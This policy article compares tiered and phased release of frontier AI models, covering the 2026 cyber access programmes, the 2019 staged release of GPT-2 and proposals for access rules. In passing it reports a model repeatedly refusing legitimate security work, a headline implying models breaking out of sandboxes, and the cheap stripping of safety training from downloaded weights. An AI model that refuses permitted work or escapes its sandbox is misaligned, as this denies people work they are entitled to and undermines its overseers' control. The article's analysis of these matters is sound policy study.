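# Tiered and Phased Release of Frontier AI Capabilities, Compared with Trade Schedules and Their Exception Lists

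## What tiered and phased release mean

Tiered release and phased release are two ways for a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to control who can use a powerful new system or one of its dangerous abilities. In a tiered release, different groups of users get different capabilities, or different safeguards on the same model, at the same time. In a phased release, which many writers call staged release, access widens in steps or stronger versions follow weaker ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, used both in 2026, mainly for abilities in computer security and biology.

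A model that can find a vulnerability in a large program, meaning a flaw that lets an outsider steal data or take control, helps the program's maintainers repair it. A criminal can use the same help to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. Because the model's skill is the same in both cases, a developer who wants to help only the maintainers has to look at the user as well as the request.

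In April 2026 Anthropic gave this ability, in its model Claude Mythos Preview, to a short list of organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. In the same month OpenAI extended its programme for vetted professionals to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). Individuals could start by verifying their identity on a web page. Any customer may use Anthropic's ordinary models for milder forms of this work, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws, without joining the scheme for security workers described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

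### Three tiers, and change over time

Under restricted access, only organisations named by the developer or a government may use a capability. There is no published standard that others could meet to qualify. Under sensitive access, anyone who passes a stated check of identity, purpose or profession may use the capability. A developer's scheme for running these checks is called a trusted access programme. Under general access, any customer may use the capability on ordinary terms.

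Actual programmes do not always fit into one tier. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security workers three levels of access. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a government photo ID, describes the work, and can expect an answer in about two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with permission. Anthropic publishes a list of acceptable evidence for this level, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report, but may still reject an applicant who has the evidence. Specialized Access covers tests on power grids and interbank transfer systems. Anthropic reviews each application for it together with the US government and sets no target date. All three levels have an application form and so formally count as sensitive access, but applicants for Specialized Access can predict the outcome so poorly that in practice it is close to restricted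 access.

Tiered release gives different users different capabilities at the same time, while phased release changes what users get over time. A developer can use either alone. It may sort its users into tiers with no plan to move anything between them, or it may give the whole public a weak version first and a strong one afterwards, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. The two can also be combined. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that all approved Daybreak Red customers would follow "over the coming weeks". This release is phased but stays inside a vetted tier, so the public will still have no access once it is complete.

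An access list records such decisions. The term can mean a list of users, such as the partners of Project Glasswing, or a list of capabilities, such as the one OpenAI keeps for Daybreak. OpenAI's list has a row for each group of models and a column for each class of customer: standard access, Daybreak Blue (the tier for most defenders) and Daybreak Red.

### What a developer can vary

A developer can adjust four things: the model's strength, the number of users, the features that come with the model, and the strictness of its refusals and misuse filters.

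The obvious way to tier a release is by strength. A company can sell a weaker model to the public and keep a stronger one for a few users. It can also vary strength by subject within a single product, so that a customer whose request is blocked still gets an answer from a less capable model. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's public model of November 2026, passes blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explained.

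Limiting the number of users makes it practical to monitor what they do. Anthropic's default caps are 75 approved users per organisation for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. On Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its cap loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

Fine-tuning matters most among the features, because a customer who trains a model further on their own examples can weaken its tendency to refuse. Tools matter too, since a model that can run commands or browse the web can carry out a plan as well as describe it. OpenAI's developer documentation for Daybreak Blue lists web search, a hosted command line and computer use as supported, and fine-tuning as unsupported. Privacy settings matter as well. Under the zero data retention option, OpenAI stores none of a customer's requests, so it has little view of what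 the customer is doing. For that reason, OpenAI warned in April 2026 that its more permissive cyber models might come with limits on the option.

Strictness takes more explaining, because a refusal can arise in two places. The developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers and block some of them from outside. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) contains an internal test that separates the two. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced attack techniques, such as ways around a login or chains of exploits, and counted how often they complied:

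| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue (outside filters removed) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red (trained to refuse less) | 95.0% |

Nearly all the difference on these requests came from retraining rather than from removing the outside filters, because the model kept refusing without them. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be more skilled at some of these tasks, and a count of completed requests does not show whether the answers worked. Still, two customers who both have "trusted access" may have very different levels of access.

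A developer can create two tiers from one model using filters alone. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, and Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable's safeguards make it possible to offer that model to all users. A developer can also loosen filters without changing the tiers. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in Anthropic's early testing. Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before, which would mean that most of the blocks it eliminated were false alarms, but both the figure and the claim come from the company.

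### Capability thresholds

A developer usually restricts a model because it has reached a threshold in the developer's safety framework, the published document that sets out which capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic describes the principle behind its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, as "if-then": if a model exceeds a certain level of capability, for instance in biology that could help make weapons, the company must introduce stricter safeguards. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has a High and a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, without anyone directing it step by step. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI placed its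 model Astra at the Critical level, the first model it had put there.

Thresholds lead to access tiers because the stricter filters they trigger, if applied to everyone, also block honest researchers. In an October 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed vetting these researchers for trustworthiness and the benefit of their work, then relaxing the standard safeguards for those who passed. The vetting was meant to compensate for the lighter filtering of their requests.

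A threshold determines when a restriction begins but not when it ends, because a model that has crossed the threshold does not become less capable afterwards. The restriction can end only if safeguards improve, the capability becomes common elsewhere, or the company changes the threshold. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its policy by May 2026, and in the eighth it revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 after Astra had come near the Critical level. A rewrite may tighten the rules as easily as loosen them, but each company writes the rules it has to follow.

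### Reasons for widening in steps

One reason to begin with few users is to find faults while they can still do little harm. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, and it updates its models and safety systems as it learns how people use them and get around the safeguards. Early users can also find faults that aren't dangerous. Security researchers with early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber complained that it kept refusing legitimate work, and OpenAI trained the next version with that in mind. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed 57.3% of the requests in the test above.

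The other main reason is to give defenders a head start. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, it argued that such capabilities would soon spread to less careful actors and that the software industry needed time to prepare (quoted in Willison, 2026). Some evidence suggests that the time was useful. By the start of June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). However, the benefit depends on how many of these flaws defenders repair before less careful actors gain similar capabilities.

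Critics also object that too few defenders get access. Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks said in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) that a capability in the hands of 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". OpenAI, whose own programme admits far more people, took a similar line in its cybersecurity action plan, rejecting both unrestricted release and limiting access to a small number of selected organisations. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay concerned with AI systems that might seize power rather than with hackers, makes a broader objection. It argues that if companies keep their best models to themselves, the public sees less of what AI can do, and society is more likely to fall behind in understanding and reacting to it.

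Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about the safety practices of AI companies, doubted for different reasons that phasing does much. In *Staged release*, he observes that the term had a definite meaning when OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that let anyone run the model on their own computer. It has become vague for models that customers reach only through the company's servers. It might mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting only a few users at first, or temporarily switching off features such as fine-tuning. He argues that most new models are only slightly better than those already available, so there is no large jump to smooth out. He also argues that a company has already dealt with the problems a staged release would reveal if it tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a safety margin, makes its model hard to trick and monitors its use.

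He qualifies this heavily. His impression was that no company was doing all of that very well, and he expected staging to matter more once small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. He tentatively recommended first releasing frontier models without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work through long tasks), or giving fuller access only to trusted users or to few enough users that the company can monitor them closely. One commenter replied that whether to release weights is a separate key question. Staging at least implies that a company does not publish the weights on the first day, and it cannot recall them once copies are circulating.

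Stein-Perlman wrote before models had, in his view, shown warning signs of dangerous capability. OpenAI's rating of Astra suggests that this part of his argument no longer holds for cybersecurity. The part about other safeguards holds up better, but it applies to a company that has finished building them. In June 2026 Anthropic said it had spent "the past few months" improving its filters and that they were now robust enough for a general release. Help Net Security added that over 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. If that is right, the restricted period was useful because it gave Anthropic time to build the protections that later made it unnecessary. His argument also does little to weaken the case for tiering, because a hospital's security team would have reason to want the unfiltered model even if the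 filters were perfect.

### When a promise to widen access has been kept

Both main reasons for phasing imply that the restriction is temporary. A head start that never ends is an exclusion, and a company cannot keep learning from its first fifty users forever. It is therefore fair to ask whether access widened as promised. A developer or government keeps such a commitment when it says beforehand what will trigger wider access, that thing happens, and the wider group then gets the capability. Four questions test this: whether an exit condition was stated in advance, who decides, what the decider loses by delaying, and what was still restricted at the end.

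An exit condition is the date, test result or event on which a capability moves to a wider tier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that when the company launched Mythos 5, it had "a goal of opening up more broadly in the future". Nobody could ever show that the company had failed to meet that goal. OpenAI's timeline of "coming weeks" for GPT-6 Cyber is loose, but an observer can check it. An expiry rule is stricter than either because it ends a restriction on a set date unless those who want to keep it act to renew it.

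The company mostly decides when to release a model to each tier. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it moves to customers, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) assigns oversight to an internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI foundation's board. Such reviews may be rigorous, but no outsider can force a company to open a tier when a model passes.

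The harm from delay is harder to judge. A company that holds back a model gives up sales and risks losing the market to a rival, so it has a reason to widen access. Yet a restricted tier can also earn money. Anthropic charged Glasswing participants $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) for Mythos Preview, compared with $10 for the public Fable 5 in June, though it also gave out up to $100 million in credits. A government that restricts access loses no sales, and it is likely to be blamed more for an attack than for a delay.

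Announcements most easily obscure what remains restricted. Anthropic went from giving a handful of organisations access to releasing a public model of the same class in under three months, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out, but the public version came with filters on the abilities that had caused the restriction. A restriction can also end without wider access. OpenAI never moved GPT-5.5-Cyber to its standard or Daybreak Blue customers, and will withdraw the model from its API on 1 February 2027. If a restriction presented as temporary has no working exit condition, or is renewed without limit, it amounts to a permanent exemption. That may be the right policy for a capability too dangerous for general use, but then the promise of later access was misleading.

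Trade agreements are a useful comparison because governments have long used them for the same two tasks, sorting items by sensitivity and promising to open the sensitive ones later. Members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), for instance, kept some products out of their tariff cuts under a Temporary Exclusion List, admitted others later and more slowly under a Sensitive List, and left out a third group with no end date under a General Exception List. Trade schedules are also usually more specific than AI access policies. Each entry is a tariff line, one product category in a country's customs schedule, so anyone can count how many lines a government promised to open, by when, and how many it did open. Some trade promises are old enough to have fallen due, whereas AI companies have been making such promises for only a few years. No published proposal appears to apply lists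 of this kind to AI, so the comparison is an analogy between two practices that developed separately.

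## GPT-2 in 2019: a staged release that ended in full publication

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. Given an opening line, GPT-2 could continue for a page or more, and about half of its attempts on well-covered topics such as Brexit were reasonable. OpenAI published a much smaller version and a technical paper, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) attributes this decision to fears that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages.

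At that point OpenAI had not promised to release the rest. It called the decision an experiment, admitted it was not sure the decision was right, and undertook only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In May it published a second, larger version and began to speak of a "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its earlier stance. Two more versions followed:

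| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published version | Share of full size | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size. (OpenAI at first gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.)

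In May OpenAI also listed factors it had weighed before taking the second step, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how much human help this took, how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar, what uses and misuses had come to light, and the demand for beneficial uses. It set no threshold for any of these, but hoped that research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to go further. By August the default had changed, and OpenAI planned to publish the full model "in a few months" unless a research partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, changed its mind. This exit condition was loose but usable, and OpenAI met it in November.

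The release was tiered as well as staged. From May OpenAI shared the two largest versions with partners it chose itself, and in August it named four universities and institutes that were studying disinformation, extremism, bias and the detection of machine-written text. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) interpreted GPT-2's staging as an attempt to buy time. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the early testers, partly because testers the developer picks may seem likely to lose their access if they publish unflattering results.

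### The evidence OpenAI gathered

OpenAI set out its evidence in a technical report in August and revised the report in November. The most direct evidence came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, who worked with OpenAI. They found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August that such results made it more cautious.

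The scores in the table come from Cornell's later comparison of model sizes. They instead made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model, which scored only 0.19 points above the version already public. The methods appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the published form of this research, describes an experiment with the same three sizes of model. The researchers recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed them either a New York Times story about North Korea or a text that GPT-2 had generated from the story's opening. In the first round, on 24 July 2019, each version of the text had 125 readers. The researchers tested the three models on different dates, so part of any gap may reflect who happened to answer that day, and with groups of this size, a difference of 0.19 points may be due entirely to chance.

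Either way, the result supports OpenAI's conclusion that the last step added little, but it does not show that the earlier steps were safe. In a staged release, each new version is compared with the previous one, which is already public, and small steps can add up to a large one without any single step looking alarming. The score rose by 0.84 points from the second version to the fourth.

The detection results were less encouraging. OpenAI estimated in August that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be useful, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. For the final release, it built its own detector by training an existing language model, RoBERTa, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. This detector caught about 95% of the generated text, which OpenAI still thought too low for a detector working alone. If a website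 carried a million posts by real people, wrongly flagging 5% of them would produce 50,000 false accusations, compared with 1,000 at an error rate of 0.1%. OpenAI also found that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that a detector's accuracy depended heavily on the settings used to generate the text. It published the detector although it recognised that this would help people learn to evade it.

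OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of misuse so far. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for such uses and no actual cases. This evidence concerned the smaller versions, since the full one was not yet public, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, showed that fine-tuning GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) produced models that wrote synthetic propaganda for each.

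When OpenAI released the full model, no detector had reached the accuracy the company considered necessary, and a partner had demonstrated a harmful use. Neither stopped the release, because OpenAI had never required that detection work or that misuse be impossible. In favour of release, the full model's text was only slightly more credible than the previous version's, and there were no known cases of misuse. Other people were also building the same model, which OpenAI could not prevent.

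### The replications

OpenAI had expected this. In February it wrote that some researchers could reproduce its results. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people more time to discuss the implications.

The first well-documented attempt to replicate GPT-2 took less than four months. In June Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2. He had never worked with this type of model. He spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and Google gave him access to its specialised chips through a research programme. He intended to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but he ultimately held it back. In *Addendum*, an evaluation of the model, he judged that releasing it would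 have less impact than releasing the original, but that others might use it as a shortcut to something more powerful.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, did publish their own full-size model. They and their colleagues described it in *OpenGPT-2* in August, after OpenAI had released its third version, and made the weights available to anyone. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google had again provided. The model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard test sets. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to replicate, and that two students with no experience in language modelling had shown it was not. They added that large language models were also the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders.

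From then on, anyone could download a model of roughly the same ability as the one OpenAI was still withholding. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. The last two or three months of waiting therefore did little to keep such models from people who might misuse them. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of a complete staged release.

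The earlier months of the delay are easier to defend. Several other developers also held back their largest models, including Hugging Face, AI21 Labs, and the team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built the text generator Grover. OpenAI took this as a sign that coordination was difficult but possible. Leahy's decision also suggests this, since he could have ended the delay in July and chose not to. But the delay depended on everyone's restraint, so one person's disagreement was enough to end it after about six months.

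### The criticism

Complaints began within a day of the announcement. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) that academics were accusing OpenAI of seeking media attention for a model that contained nothing new. Howard did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but he set out the case for release because he thought that case had received little careful attention. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, also took no position on the decision to withhold most of the model, but it objected to the way OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

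Others thought that secrecy was bad for research, and the Brown team's experience gives this some support. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its training data, so the students had to guess, and they repeatedly tried and failed to contact GPT-2's developers. They built a substitute dataset, OpenWebText, and released it. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month that year. Many researchers evidently needed the dataset that OpenAI had withheld, though its secrecy did not stop them for long.

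OpenAI answered that AI researchers would eventually have to decide what not to publish, as people in biotechnology and computer security already did, and that GPT-2 was a chance to practise. In May it partly accommodated the researchers by publishing a sample of its training data and about 250,000 texts generated by each version of the model. OpenAI also had defenders. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been easier to produce, that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth, and that AI research could only continue sustainably if developers considered how others might misuse their models.

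Jack Clark, who helped write the original announcement, later had doubts about this kind of reasoning. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he said that justifying present policy by imagined future risks is a big problem, because nobody can tell in advance how severe those risks will be. He was thinking mainly of governments, which he believed seldom give up a power once they have it.

### Why the schedule finished

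OpenAI did give this power back, and the circumstances made that easy. The release had only four stages, and OpenAI had trained all the models before the first, so it did not have to reconsider its plan each time it built a stronger one. Other people could copy the model, and once they had, OpenAI gained little by withholding its own.

The risk was also modest, because even the full model's prose was only slightly more convincing than what was already public. By May 2024, Willison noted, anyone could train a model the size of the smallest version from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. The fourth circumstance, low commercial value, is an inference. OpenAI gave away every version it published, and its agreement for sharing models with partners was non-commercial, so it had no obvious sales to lose. If anything, delay would have hurt OpenAI, because an unfinished schedule would have spoiled the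 test case.

The publication was complete as far as the model was concerned, but OpenAI never released the full training dataset.

### From published weights to hosted access

OpenAI kept GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2 it announced in 2020, on its own servers and let approved users send requests to it instead of publishing the weights. It did so partly for commercial reasons and partly because it feared misuse such as mass-produced disinformation. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this approach and contrasted it with the GPT-2 release. Under structured access, people can use a model without getting the information they would need to copy or alter it. The developer controls who uses the model and for what, and prevents users from getting round those controls by modifying the model or building their own version. The GPT-2 release does not qualify because OpenAI had only chosen which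 files to disclose, and anyone who had them could retrain the model as they liked. Withholding the larger versions was also a crude control, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including harmless work. With GPT-3, OpenAI could generally allow some uses, ban others such as spam, and judge the rest case by case. It could also monitor customers and block those who broke the rules.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places release choices on a scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on a website, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman, also the first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, found that developers had limited access to language models more often since that release, especially large companies with powerful models. Staging had become less reliable for models whose weights were due to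 be published. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Hosting makes it harder for outsiders to study a model, but it lets the developer withdraw a user's access or remove a capability for everyone after release. OpenAI could no longer do either with GPT-2 after November 2019. Developers of hosted models, including those running the trusted access programmes of 2026, can narrow access again even after widening it as promised.

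## Proposals for deciding who gets access

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has to decide who gets access, either by a published rule or case by case. Kembery and Reed complained in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (2024) that companies mostly decided case by case and explained little. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without giving criteria for a trusted party. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that publishing seemed irresponsible, but Meta had not explained how it would judge this.

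Four published designs each propose a rule for deciding who gets access. They differ on what to sort (users, capabilities or whole systems) and on whether the developer should do the sorting.

### A table of users and kinds of access

Kembery and Reed want each company to adopt a Responsible Access Policy and record its decisions in an Access Assessment Matrix. Each row is a group of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Each column is a way of reaching the model: a chat window, a programming interface for sending requests, an interface for fine-tuning, or a download of the weights. The colour of each cell shows whether there is strong evidence that the access would be safe and highly beneficial, whether the question needs more research, or whether the harms might outweigh the benefits.

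To decide whether academics may fine-tune a model, a company would check the cell where the research community's row meets the fine-tuning column. To fill in that cell reliably, the company has to test the model separately under each kind of access, because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a chat window does not. It also has to estimate each group's skill, time and resources, and decide beforehand how strong the evidence must be. If the evidence is unclear, the company can gather more by letting a group use the model for a sustained period through a closely monitored interface. Kembery and Reed advise special caution about downloads, which are irreversible.

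The matrix is coarse because it does not distinguish between subjects. One cell covers everything researchers might do through a chat window, from translation to writing exploits. A company that wants to help security researchers with exploits but not with pathogens would need a separate matrix for each subject. OpenAI's later list for Daybreak is structured similarly but avoids this problem because it covers only cybersecurity.

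### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a policy research group, designed its proposal around cybersecurity from the start. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and co-authors, proposes "differential access", which means shaping who can use AI with advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. They think developers usually consider whether criminals could misuse a capability, but seldom whether important defenders could use it safely. Refusing everyone can leave defenders without tools that some of their attackers already have, because attackers may steal a model, build their own, or use an open one slightly behind the best. The paper calls this an "offensive overhang".

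They describe three approaches. Under Promote Access, a developer opens low-risk capabilities widely and encourages defenders to adopt them, for example with discounts or grants. Under Manage Access, the developer gives medium-risk capabilities to users it has vetted. Under Deny by Default, only a few chosen defenders get the most dangerous capabilities or, at the extreme, only the developer and governments do. This last approach suits a system that would give a poorly funded hacker the powers of a state. The three correspond roughly to general, sensitive and restricted access, although Manage Access can also mean a small group that the developer picks by hand.

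A developer chooses among them in six steps:

1. It scores the model's cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (those of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another is a 5.
2. It sets a goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries.
3. It assesses the defenders who could serve that goal and selects some of them.
4. It settles on one of the three approaches.
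5. It makes organisational arrangements, such as early access or technical help.
6. It puts technical controls in place, such as identity checks and monitoring.

*Asymmetry by Design* takes its scale from the UK's AI Security Institute but doesn't tie any score to a particular approach. It presents the process as a flexible framework, so two developers could follow every step and reach different results.

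The third step depends on an organisation's maturity and criticality. Maturity means that the organisation is secure enough to be trusted with the capability and has the staff to use it, and criticality means that many others depend on it. Keystone Defenders, such as Apple, Microsoft and government security agencies, have both. Low-Maturity Critical Actors, which include many operators of power, water and transport systems, lack expertise or run equipment designed decades ago. Force Multipliers, which include independent researchers and universities, are skilled but less critical. They are second in the queue, but are also expected to be among the first to lose access if a model's capability jumps, because they are numerous and hard to supervise.

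For Low-Maturity Critical Actors, the report mostly recommends working through their suppliers. In all five of the infrastructure attacks or series of attacks it reviews, the main problem was a badly configured system. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company that hackers attacked in 2021, had not required a second proof of identity for remote logins, and a model that discovers unknown software flaws would have been little help with that.

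A year later, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave named partners early access to a powerful model. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) notes that this closely matched the earlier report's scheme for a "rapid response force" of Keystone Defenders. Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation appear in both. But the paper argues that neither Glasswing nor OpenAI's broader Trusted Access for Cyber came with a concrete strategy for using access to protect the organisations most in need. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities have underinvested in security for years. They got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce, and AI makes attacks cheaper. Security companies have little incentive to build products for such small and varied customers.

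The two authors compare the restricted period to a pandemic lockdown, which is useful only if someone develops and distributes a vaccine in the meantime. They want a government-backed programme to decide which defenders need help first, turn models into tools that work in a water plant or hospital, and send engineers to install them. They cite an American programme investing more than $40 million in automated patching for hospitals. They acknowledge that restricting access delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to verify, and creates a divide between organisations that have the technology and those that do not.

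Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* adds two practical obstacles. Anthropic's Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, and a hospital that needs its systems all day cannot stop to install every patch. If such operators can't keep up with repairs, finding vulnerabilities faster gives attackers more openings. The paper calls for the federal government to negotiate agreements covering current and future models, so that priority users keep their access as capabilities advance. The IAPS memo *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, written before Glasswing, had already called for grants, training and technical help.

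This criticism complicates any test of whether access has widened. A programme could admit thousands more users on schedule and still leave a rural hospital as exposed as before, if none of those users protected it.

### Tiers set by regulators

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would take decisions about access away from developers. It separates the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may have it, and sorts whole systems into tiers by purpose. Tier 1, AI for Learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, is for research and business, and its stronger systems require registration, proof of identity and monitoring. Tier 3, Full-Scale Frontier AI, is for vetted organisations with approved purposes, which access the model through a controlled interface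 that logs their use. The weights are not published.

Toh and Jain would keep frontier weights private because safeguards are easy to remove from a downloaded model. In one experiment they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. A safety test of the original model is therefore weak evidence about the altered copies in circulation.

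Regulators would assess each system on four axes. The first is capability, and tests of dangerous abilities should carry the most weight at the border between Tiers 2 and 3. The second is autonomy, on a scale from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or change its own deployment. The third is how serious a failure would be in the system's field, which would be high for aviation or power grids. The fourth combines the system's declared purpose with evidence of its safety. The highest tier on any axis would determine the system's tier, so a developer could not get a frontier model into Tier 1 by declaring it a teaching aid.

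The rule is X ≤ B, where X is the breadth of access, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone), and B is the greatest breadth allowed. B may never rise when capability, autonomy or possible harm increases, and may never fall when demonstrated safety improves. The rule gives no values, so it cannot determine how broad access should be in a particular case.

Toh and Jain place a ceiling above the tiers, the Capability Boundary, and hold that nobody should build or deploy a system beyond it on any terms. B is zero at the ceiling. This rule would exclude even the developer and governments, which can keep using a model under the strictest form of Deny by Default. The boundary comes from another document by Toh's organisation, the SAFE AI Foundation, which defines it as the point past which humans cannot keep effective control. The boundary's five dimensions are capability, behaviour,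 society, governance and ethics. The paper on tiers gives no number or test for the boundary, so a regulator could not tell from that paper alone whether a model had crossed it.

### One capability under two designs

Suppose a developer has a general-purpose model that finds flaws in large programs as well as an experienced specialist, can write exploits for them, and works for hours without supervision. It would score 4 on the IAPS scale, which suggests Manage Access. Under MAIAM, its ability to work for long periods with delegated authority gives it an autonomy level of 3, which moves it towards Tier 3 even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. The table applies each design to four possible users. The entries are inferences, because neither design has exact cut-offs.

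| User | Differential access | Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a major operating system | Full access with minimal safeguards | Vetted, logged access |
| Independent security researcher | Help with a demonstration exploit, but not with a detailed attack plan | Uncertain, since Tier 3 is mainly for vetted organisations |
| Water utility | Help mainly through its security suppliers | Vetted access if its own safeguards are adequate |
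| Member of the public | The same model with risky cyber requests blocked | A weaker system from a lower tier |

The researcher might still get Tier 3 access, because Toh and Jain provide for vetted researchers and auditors. However, they discuss this access mainly as a way to test AI systems, whereas this researcher wants to test other people's software.

For the public, the two designs differ in how they treat filters. Ee and co-authors treat safeguards as lowering a model's capability, which can make it suitable for general access. In MAIAM, good safeguards can give a system the broadest access its tier permits, but cannot move it below the tier that its capability or autonomy requires. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a filtered public version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, therefore fits easily into the first design. It would fit into the second only if regulators classified the filtered product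 as a separate, weaker system, a case Toh and Jain do not discuss.

The designs also differ in how much help they require for defenders. X ≤ B is only an upper limit, so a regulator could satisfy it by admitting nobody. *Asymmetry by Design* asks developers to help some defenders even under Deny by Default. If the model in the example became so fast at finding and exploiting flaws that existing ways of reporting them broke down, the independent researcher would probably lose access. The operating-system maker might lose direct access too, but the model's owner could still run simulated attacks on the maker's systems or warn it of flaws the model had found. MAIAM would keep the stronger model in Tier 3 until it reached the ceiling, and the regulator would set the conditions of access.

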